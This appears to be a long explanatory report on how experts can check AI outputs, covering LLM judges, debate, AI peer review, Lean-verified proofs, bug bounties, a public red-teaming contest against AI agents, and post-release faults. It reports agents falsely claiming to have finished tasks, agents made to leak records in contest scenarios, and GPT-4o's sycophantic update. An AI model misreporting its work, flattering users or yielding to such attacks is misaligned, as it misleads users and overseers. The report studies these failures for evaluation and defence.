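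A more powerful judge was not necessarily safer either. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task three times out of three, while Opus 4.8 solved it once. With Haiku as the judge, only four of the 96 programs were faulty but highly scored. The percentages probably won't carry over to other work, because they come from four small tasks, two of which were so easy that no faulty programs slipped through. It is still worth testing a judge on similar problems with known answers before relying on its grades, though in open research there may be no such problems.

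Judges can also reward an agent for claiming to have finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where that claim is untrue, such as when an airline agent promises a customer a refund but the database has no record of one. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, and in 616 of those failures they still claimed success in their closing message.

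Advani tried five judge models with five kinds of prompt. None had an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even when the prompt included the task's full requirements. Confident closing language raised the scores the judges gave, whether or not the agent had done the job. On a second benchmark, where agents left no closing message, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing.

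A simple statistical classifier based on words and word pairs did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. For the same number of flagged conversations, such classifiers caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. But they have to be trained on conversations whose true outcome is already known, and they may stop working when agents' behavior changes. The judges included models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were no longer the strongest by late 2026, so newer judges may miss fewer false successes.

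The most useful finding for triage may be how much the share of false successes varied by task. They made up only 3 per cent of the agents' failures in telephone and internet support, where a simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked, but 45 per cent in airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail. If a program can look up the refund in the database, a model doesn't need to judge the conversation.

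### Giving the judge a critic

In debate, AI systems argue before a judge that may be weaker than they are, in the hope that an opponent will expose faults the judge would miss alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version in which one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. They compared this with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check.

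Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections barely changed. That is roughly the result to hope for when trying to reduce an expert's workload without losing valid outputs.

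Elasky and colleagues think that for a pairing to succeed, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges checked much less after receiving a critique and tended to summarise it. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, as they acknowledge, and the successful pairings were also the more capable ones.

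Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. A single critique gave the judge most of the benefit of debate with less computation, so the useful part of debate looks a lot like OSVerify, in which one model names a fault and another checks whether it is real. The same arrangement might save an expert time, but these experiments had no human judges and no questions that only an expert can settle. A judge can test a critic's claim if it can run a program or work through a puzzle, but on a disputed philosophical argument, the critique may give it only a second opinion.

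### What scientists thought of AI reviewers

When work has no answer key, experts can rate each criticism that an AI reviewer makes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence. The criticisms came from reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the reviews were the journals' original human ones, and the rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

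On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models' scores did not differ significantly from the human score. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the issues they raised did not appear in any human review.

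The format may have favoured the AI reviewers, because a high share of good criticisms is easier to reach when making fewer of them. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper and asked for supporting quotations. The human reviewers had no such limit and made nearly nine criticisms on average, including small ones that an editor might still want.

Two AI reviewers also overlapped in 21 per cent of their criticisms, against 3 per cent for two humans, so a panel of AI reviewers would find fewer different problems than its size suggests. Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers didn't share. The most damaging were a poor grasp of a subfield's customs, losing track of material in long papers with many files, and treating minor issues as serious. They conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones. Both the low overlap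 between human reviewers and the extra issues that AI found support this.

Checking the criticisms took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes each. At that rate, an expert would need about 40 minutes to judge a typical AI review of four points. That is worthwhile if one of those points saves her from spending a day on a badly flawed paper, but not if she has to read the whole paper closely anyway. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the AI reviews reduced anyone's total reviewing time.

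### What a machine-checked proof settles

All of these filters are more reliable for rejecting outputs than for accepting them. When 5 per cent of outputs are valid, only about one in nine of those that pass a filter with a TNR of 60 per cent is valid. By contrast, if a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true, but a result without a formal proof may still be valid.

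The most dramatic example so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. Some zeros, called trivial, are easy to find. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have a real part of one half.

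Alpöge published 175,187 Lean files, containing about 17 million lines, instead of a conventional paper. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to finish. In a later post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he admitted that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

Garbage of this kind doesn't affect correctness, because Lean passes every step to a small program called the kernel, which rejects any step that breaks fixed logical rules. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written several versions in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the same bug is unlikely to be in every version.

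Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking the proof at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, Lean's kernel accepted them all again in a separate run, and an independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. Others repeated these checks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, in case code in the original files could interfere with the result.

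### What people still have to check

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean can't confirm that the statement it has checked is the Riemann Hypothesis. A small mistake in the wording could make the theorem worthless. For example, the zeta function has no zeros with a real part greater than 1, so a version that covered only that region would be easy to prove but wouldn't settle the hypothesis.

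*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, as part of work on Mathlib, more than a year before the proof appeared. Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This gave reviewers an unusual advantage, because nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit the proof, and people had to read only a short statement and the definitions behind it, not 17 million lines.

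People also have to judge whether a proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof, are acceptable. Lean can only list them. If someone adds the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom, Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. Rubinstein found that Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A follow-up result shows why the list matters. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check confirmed the code compiles, but that the code relies on three extra axioms, which are supposed to be known theorems from published papers. Even a slightly overstated axiom could undermine the result, so the extension remains unconfirmed until somebody compares each axiom with the theorem it replaces.

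Understanding the argument is taking longer than certifying it. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems, and it passed checks by six kernels. Rubinstein's draft explanation, written with help from several AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. On 2 December Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter account in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but she states in the abstract that it does not derive a key arithmetic bound. Root.cz also mentions two AI-assisted accounts of more than a thousand pages each, neither of which has had a full independent human review.

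By the start of December nobody had reported a serious error in the proof. But unwire.hk found that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Several kernels have accepted the proof, but acceptance by mathematicians also depends on whether they can explain the argument and use its ideas elsewhere.

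### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A famous problem that already has a formal statement and dozens of volunteers is about the easiest case for this kind of checking. The manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are probably closer to what reviewers will usually face. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of related results.

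If the 42 per cent of main results that have a formal version were spread evenly over the 372 groups, about 216 groups would still need someone to read the argument. At one week per group, this would take one expert more than four years, and no single expert knows all the fields. For the other 156 or so, people would still have to compare the formal statements with the claims in the manuscripts. Many of those statements probably had no counterpart in Mathlib, so reviewers would have to check new definitions too.

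Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error broke the argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. (This is presumably why Eigner and colleagues counted 719.) OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the errors, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with finding the sign error.

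Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this includes only the mistakes that somebody happened to find, so it is not an estimate of the error rate. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who also checked the Riemann proof, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about proofs without a Lean version.

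Some of the manuscripts are too badly written for an expert to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae quotes another mathematician with a similar reaction, though a third thought the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than usual.

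An unreadable paper could still contain a correct proof, and a Lean version could confirm that without anyone understanding it. But a mathematician would have to judge whether the result is new and whether the method could help with other problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians also suspect the model chose some of the questions itself, because they are so specialised that nobody at OpenAI seems likely to have thought of them. In those cases an expert has to decide whether the question was worth answering before spending a week on the answer.

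## How outside contestants find faults, and who judges their findings

An organisation that is short of experts can also invite outsiders to look for faults, usually by offering a prize. Hundreds of contestants may try things that nobody on its staff would think of, and their search takes none of the experts' time. But somebody still has to decide which reported faults are real, and with enough reports this can take longer than the experts' own search would have.

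### What different contestants leave to judge

Some contestants try to make a system do something its developer has forbidden. This is a kind of adversarial testing, a deliberate search for cases in which a system fails. The organiser can describe in advance what counts as success, such as getting an assistant to reveal another customer's address. A program or a language model can then check most attempts against that description, leaving experts to write the descriptions and settle disputes.

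Some contestants look for errors in a system's outputs, such as AI-written proofs. A good report identifies the faulty step, so an expert can usually confirm the error quickly, but she also has to read the bad reports. If nobody reports an error in a proof, she can't tell whether the proof is sound or whether nobody read it.

Contestants can also write test questions that AI systems get wrong. The organiser can run the systems automatically, but a system will also appear to fail when the contestant's answer is wrong. Suppose contestants send in 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the AI systems correctly answer 90 per cent of the rest. The systems then appear to fail 145 questions, 95 because they answered incorrectly and 50 because the contestant's answer is wrong. If the organiser keeps only these 145, the share with wrong answers rises from 5 to 34 per cent, and an expert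 has to check them all to find the wrong answers.

Essays that argue against the organiser's own view require the most judgement. An essay may raise an objection the organiser never considered, but the judges have to read every entry in full and decide how good the argument is without an answer key.

### A contest to break AI agents

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in which people attacked AI agents (language models with tools that let them take actions). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it as the largest public contest of its kind up to then. The agents ran on 22 models from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and contestants did not know which model they were attacking. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with its own rules and a forbidden result. In one, the agent worked as a medical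 clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and a contestant succeeded if the agent revealed another patient's information. The records and tools were imitations, so successful attacks did no damage.

Contestants had to write every attack by hand and keep successful ones secret until 30 days after the contest. Each person could score only once for a given model and scenario. According to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the $171,800 in prize money was for:

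| Achievement | Total prizes |
|---|---|
| Ranking high for number of successful attacks | $86,000 |
| Each successful attack, as a share of a common pool | $45,000 |
| Being first to succeed in all of a round's scenarios against one model | $25,800 |
| Finding harmless requests that an agent wrongly refused | $10,000 |
| Succeeding for the first time, for 50 newcomers | $5,000 |

The prizes for wrongly refused requests make sense because an agent that refused everything would withstand every attack and be useless.

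A panel of AI judges gave contestants an instant verdict on each attempt, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to a person. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, helped calibrate the automatic judging and handled all the appeals. People could not have judged all of the roughly 1.8 million attempts, which came from almost 2,000 contestants. At one minute per attempt, that would have taken one person 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Gray Swan's summary of the results doesn't give the number of appeals, so it is unclear how much human time the judging took.

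Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Contestants succeeded in 1.47 per cent of chats with the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 6.49 per cent with the least resistant, Llama 3.3 70B. (The academic paper gives an average of 12.7 per cent because it divides the successes by user sessions instead of chats.) These rates are only a rough guide to how the models compare, because they partly reflect how persistent contestants were. Contestants had no reason to repeat a successful attack but might try a difficult case hundreds of times.

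Contestants had reason to appeal only when the AI judges rejected a real success, so appeals could not correct false successes that the judges had accepted. Instant verdicts also let contestants adjust an attempt until the judges accepted it. The total of about 62,000 successes may therefore be too high. The main finding is more reliable. When the researchers later built a benchmark from the results, they applied a stricter AI judge and kept up to five successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. They kept 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every pairing had several that also satisfied the stricter judge.

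The 62,000 successes also represent far fewer separate faults, because many attacks worked against several models and were counted once for each. Developers would have to group the successes by cause before fixing anything. But they can rerun the attacks on new models without holding another contest. The researchers tried the attacks on 19 models, including some that were not in the contest, and most of the models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

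Only 161 people, about 8 per cent of contestants, received money. The ten highest-ranked shared about $53,700, almost a third of the total. The prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack, which is cheap partly because most contestants worked for nothing. The top five each had 924 successes, so speed decided their order. The prizes encouraged contestants to cover as many models and scenarios as possible, and quickly, but paid nothing extra for finding a rare or especially dangerous fault.

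### The hours that judging takes

Even a much smaller contest can overwhelm its judges. If it receives 500 submissions and a person needs 20 minutes to judge each, the work takes 167 hours, or five and a half weeks for a specialist who can spend 30 hours a week on it. If an automatic judge settles 90 per cent of the submissions, the remaining 50 take 17 hours.

The real saving is probably smaller. The 50 cases that the automatic judge can't settle are likely to be the difficult ones, and could take the specialist an hour each. The organiser should also have a random sample of 50 of the 450 automatic verdicts checked, which would take another 17 hours. Even if every verdict in the sample is right, up to 6 per cent of the automatic verdicts could still be wrong (at 95 per cent confidence). The specialist would spend 67 hours in total, which still saves 100.

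All of this depends on a description of success that a machine can apply. Someone who reports a security flaw in a program may have found something nobody had thought to describe, and then a person has to work out what it means.

### Why curl stopped paying for reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations in phones, cars and other devices. Until the end of January 2026 its developers ran a bug bounty, which means that they paid people who found security flaws in it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counted about two reports a week in the first half of 2025. Only about 5 per cent described a real vulnerability, and about 20 per cent were what he called "AI slop", worthless reports written with AI.

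Stenberg wrote that three or four of the security team's seven members dealt with each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. A report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of the team's time. One in every 20 reports described a real vulnerability, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each one it confirmed. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

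Stenberg tried several remedies first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people did little because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the developers as saying that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. The developers had recently received seven reports in sixteen hours, and none described a vulnerability.

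The reports improved soon after the payments stopped. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 per cent by April 2026. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that worthless AI reports had practically disappeared. Better AI tools are probably the main reason, since people from more than two dozen other projects told him that they were seeing the same rise in the number and quality of reports. Ending the payments may also have helped.

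The developers' workload still grew. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). Seven reports a week at a 15 per cent confirmation rate would yield about one real vulnerability a week, compared with one every ten weeks in early 2025. If each report still took 1.5 to 12 hours, the time spent per confirmed vulnerability fell by two thirds, but the weekly total rose from 3–24 hours to 10–84 hours.

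Each report probably takes longer to check now, too. Anyone who knows the code can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but when a report correctly describes odd behaviour, somebody has to work out whether an attacker could use it. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides from October, gives "hours to days per issue" and notes that better reports take more time.

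In response, the developers announced in June, in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), that they would accept no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the pause went "fine". Since 26 October, the developers have asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that this won't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. Reports of the most serious vulnerabilities stay private because attackers can read the public ones too.

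Automation may make human contestants unnecessary for some of the searching, but it won't settle which findings matter. In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from an automatic scanner that Anthropic runs and that the project had asked to join. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Whether this is a good result depends on the standard, since 91 per cent of the reports identified a real problem but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what they would call a vulnerability.

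### Who pays for the reading

Contributing AI-written code to a project shifts work from sender to reader in the same way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports how surveyed practitioners decide whether such a contribution deserves their time. It uses the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation, testing and responsibility that a contributor leaves out and the reviewer has to supply. Even a correct change can carry this debt, for example if nobody explains why the project needs it or offers to maintain it.

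Most of the practitioners did not object to AI-written code itself, but they wanted each change to be limited in scope, to include reasons and evidence of testing, and to come from a person who would answer questions. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This increase per change is modest, so the growing number of changes is probably the bigger burden.

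Some projects have turned such expectations into rules. Researchers cited by Rahman and colleagues found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74 per cent required human involvement. A contest organiser could similarly refuse to read any report that lacks a short summary and a way to reproduce the fault. The summary may be the more useful requirement because, as Stenberg complains, AI tools now produce good demonstrations of a fault but bury them in hundreds of lines of text.

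### What prizes and deposits do to submissions

Suppose an AI-generated report costs $5 to produce and has a 1 per cent chance of winning a $1,000 prize. The expected prize is $10, so the sender gains $5 on average. Someone who sends 1,000 reports can expect ten prizes and a profit of $5,000. If each report takes 20 minutes to review, the organiser has to spend about 333 hours finding the ten winners.

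The organiser could charge a $50 deposit and return it only if the report is valid. The generated report then makes an average loss:

$1,000 × 0.01 − $5 − $50 × 0.99 = −$44.50.

A researcher who puts in $200 worth of honest effort and has a 60 per cent chance of success still gains:

$1,000 × 0.6 − $200 − $50 × 0.4 = $380.

That is only $20 less than without the deposit. A deposit of just over $5 would be enough to make the generated report unprofitable. A $50 deposit deters anyone whose $5 reports have less than about a 5 per cent chance of success.

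The deposit would not deter people who send the kind of report that curl received in 2026. With a 15 per cent chance of the same prize, someone who sends a report that costs $5 to produce would gain about $100 on average, even after the deposit. The organiser may well want those reports, but it still needs somebody to read them.

Deposits also keep out some honest people. The careful researcher has a 40 per cent chance of losing $250 in money and effort, a loss that a security company can absorb more easily than a student. In some countries $50 is several days' pay, and some contestants may have no convenient way to send it. A contestant can also lose a deposit on a useful report if the judge makes a mistake or the rules are narrow. If only confirmed vulnerabilities had counted, the 36 reports of ordinary bugs from Anthropic's scanner would each have cost their sender $50. The organiser could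 return the deposit for any report made in good faith, but somebody would have to judge which reports qualified.

Waiving the deposit for people with a good record would reduce some of these problems, but it would favour those who are already known. Newcomers may already be at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues cite research on 294 software projects under pressure from AI-generated contributions. It estimated that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors was 18 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

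The agent contest discouraged trivial entries without charging an entry fee. It paid contestants only once their winnings reached $100 and carried smaller amounts over to later contests, so a single lucky success was usually worth little. However, a newcomer who won one of the $100 prizes for a first success reached the minimum at once. This worked because AI judges handled the volume. At curl, where people read every report, a minimum payout might not have stopped anyone who could send hundreds of reports with almost no effort.

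### What an unbeaten system shows

If a system fails a share p of random trials, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and for higher failure rates it is even lower. Zero failures in 300 random trials therefore puts the rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For n trials with no failures, the upper limit is about 3/n.

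Contestants choose what to try and build on what they tried before, so their attempts are not random trials, and 300 variations on one idea may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. Contestants may also all neglect the same part of the system, which could then fail far more than 1 per cent of the time without anyone noticing. But when contestants succeed, their success rate may be much higher than the failure rate in ordinary use. According to Stenberg, most of the bugs that AI finds in curl have never affected a user.

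A short contest can leave a weak system unbeaten. The most resistant model in the 2025 contest failed in 1.47 per cent of chats. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, there would be a 48 per cent chance that none of 50 attempts succeeded. In a later contest that NIST, the US standards agency, helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and all 13 models failed at least once.

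An unclaimed prize provides some evidence. If $10,000 is on offer for a month and nobody claims it, probably none of the people who tried knew of a weakness they would have sold for less. A larger unclaimed prize is more informative because it attracts more skilled people, and the amounts are growing. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes in October 2026. An organiser could also plant a known weakness, as employers can plant errors to test a reviewer. If no contestant finds it, their failure to find anything else is much weaker evidence.

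### Verdicts that other judges might not share

In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. When it announced the winners, it conceded that a different panel could reasonably have chosen others, and a staff member told a reader that other employees might also have chosen differently. When the contest launched, the judges' own estimates of the chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level abilities in all areas) by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent.

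Readers also couldn't learn much from a prize about which arguments were good. The judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and they liked some entries for their clear arguments despite rejecting the conclusions. Several readers thought that existing replies had already refuted one winner, an essay about interest rates. Others complained that they couldn't tell which points the judges had found convincing. The judges had already read the essays, so writing a paragraph of reasons for each winner would have taken little extra time. Open Philanthropy also awarded $75,000 outside the contest to a forecasting project, whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

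An organiser without enough experts could let the public judge instead. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine how the models rank. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) simulated the effect of bad votes using 55,000 real votes on 64 models. When they replaced 10 per cent of the votes with random ones, one of the three models they followed rose five places, another fell five places and the third kept its place.

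Careless votes should matter less as more people vote. If a tenth of the votes are random, a model that would have won 60 per cent of its comparisons wins 59 per cent, and the other models also move towards 50 per cent, so the order should mostly survive. The shifts of five places are probably due in large part to small samples, since the three models together appeared in less than 10 per cent of the comparisons. Dishonest votes distort the results however many people take part. If a tenth of the votes always favour that same model, it wins 64 per cent of its comparisons. In the simulation, dishonest votes on this scale lifted one model from 36th place to 29th.

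Bad votes are hard to filter out because honest voters also disagree with each other. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and no time limit. The students' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, never rose above about 0.27 and was below zero for some comparisons. Removing everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore exclude careful voters along with careless ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which might discourage careless voting, but someone would have to read the explanations.

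## What developers learn by using their own systems

Outside contestants often get access to a system only when it is nearly ready or already on sale, and someone has to read all their submissions. A developer's own staff can start earlier by dogfooding, which means using an unreleased version for their daily work. They check its outputs anyway because they need them to be right. If an engineer asks the system to change a program she wrote, the company gets an expert's judgment of the result, and she spends little extra time beyond reporting any fault.

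### How a fault reaches the person who decides

Dogfooding can stop a bad release only if the fault occurs in staff use, someone notices and reports it, and whoever controls the release acts on the report. The expected number of reports is

reports = sessions × share with the fault × chance of noticing × chance of reporting.

Suppose staff hold 5,000 sessions a week with a new version, and a fault affects 1 per cent of them, or 50. If staff notice the fault half the time and report a fifth of what they notice, the company receives five reports. Dividing five by 5,000 gives a fault rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. The company could estimate how often staff notice and report faults by planting a known one in their version, though that would disrupt real work.

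Faults are hard to notice because AI outputs vary between attempts, so a poor answer may come from bad luck or an unclear request. The user may ask again, which solves her problem but leaves the company with no report. If she reports only that the model feels worse, engineers have little to work with, whereas a saved session lets them try to reproduce the fault. The five reports may also be worded differently and arrive among 200 complaints about other things. Whoever decides whether to act on them then has to weigh them against good test scores and a planned release date.

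### What staff can catch before release

Staff use a system for longer and on messier tasks than most tests involve. An engineer may spend a week using it on a project of several hundred files. She knows how the program should behave, so she can recognise a wrong answer that a customer might accept. If she finds a fault before release, it has taken up some of a few colleagues' time but hasn't affected customers.

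A developer who finds a fault while using her own system can also show the session to the people who will fix it. This is harder when a customer finds the fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to customers' conversations, especially those that customers had not reported. The controls protected customers but made faults harder to reproduce.

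Staff also learn about the work around the system. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. A coding benchmark could not have revealed this, because nobody has to review and maintain the code a model writes for it.

### Why staff are unusual users

Hiring more staff doesn't help if they all use the system in the same way. A thousand software engineers may never ask it for advice about a divorce, though thousands of customers do so every day. Staff also learn to avoid faults. If they know that very long conversations go wrong, they start new ones and stop reporting the problem, even though it is still there.

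Staff may also have a stake in the release. Reporting a serious fault may delay their colleagues' work, and they may own shares in the company. But they also have good reason to find embarrassing faults before customers do, so it is hard to say whether their interests make them more or less likely to report problems.

Using their own systems might even weaken the expertise that developers need to judge them. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that some worried about losing deeper technical skill or becoming less able to supervise Claude's outputs, while others welcomed the chance to think at a higher level. These are reported worries, not measured effects. If they are justified, staff in a few years will notice fewer wrong answers than staff do today.

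### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Even when insiders notice a problem, the company may decide that other evidence matters more. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

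OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the company reviewed model updates at that time. It ran automatic tests and safety evaluations, and experienced model designers spent time talking to each new model, which staff called "vibe checks". It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people respond to them. The vibe checks resembled dogfooding, except that the designers were deliberately testing the model rather than using it for their ordinary work.

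The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the automatic tests in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

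A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can make people like an answer more. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and thumbs ratings were among the trial's measures. To some extent, the trial tested whether the model had learned to earn the approval that its training rewarded. OpenAI believes that the added ratings and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

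OpenAI monitored use and feedback for two days after the release before it saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its testers. That seems right for this update, but a single case can't show how often a tester's unease is justified. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 35, and only eight of those would be faulty. Blocking all 35 would delay 27 sound updates, though blocking them may still be worthwhile when hundreds of millions of people use the product. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year,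 too few to estimate these rates well.

In the same document, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These were plans in May 2025, so the document can't show how well OpenAI followed them. It would probably also help if a tester who felt uneasy about a model collected ten conversations that bothered her, because colleagues can examine conversations more easily than a feeling.

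### Six faults in Claude that customers noticed

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when customers complained that Claude had become worse, and together they describe six faults. The first is a postmortem dated 17 September 2025. The second, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, mainly concerns Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed |
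|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September |
| Stray characters and syntax errors in outputs | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of words | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
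| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

The server fault at first sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. If those requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others, the average success rate would fall by only 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions of which the model normally answers 80 per cent correctly, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the fall would be too small to distinguish from random variation. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests were misdirected. Under the same assumption, the success rate would fall by 3.2 points, which a test might have detected if it had run on the live service during that hour.

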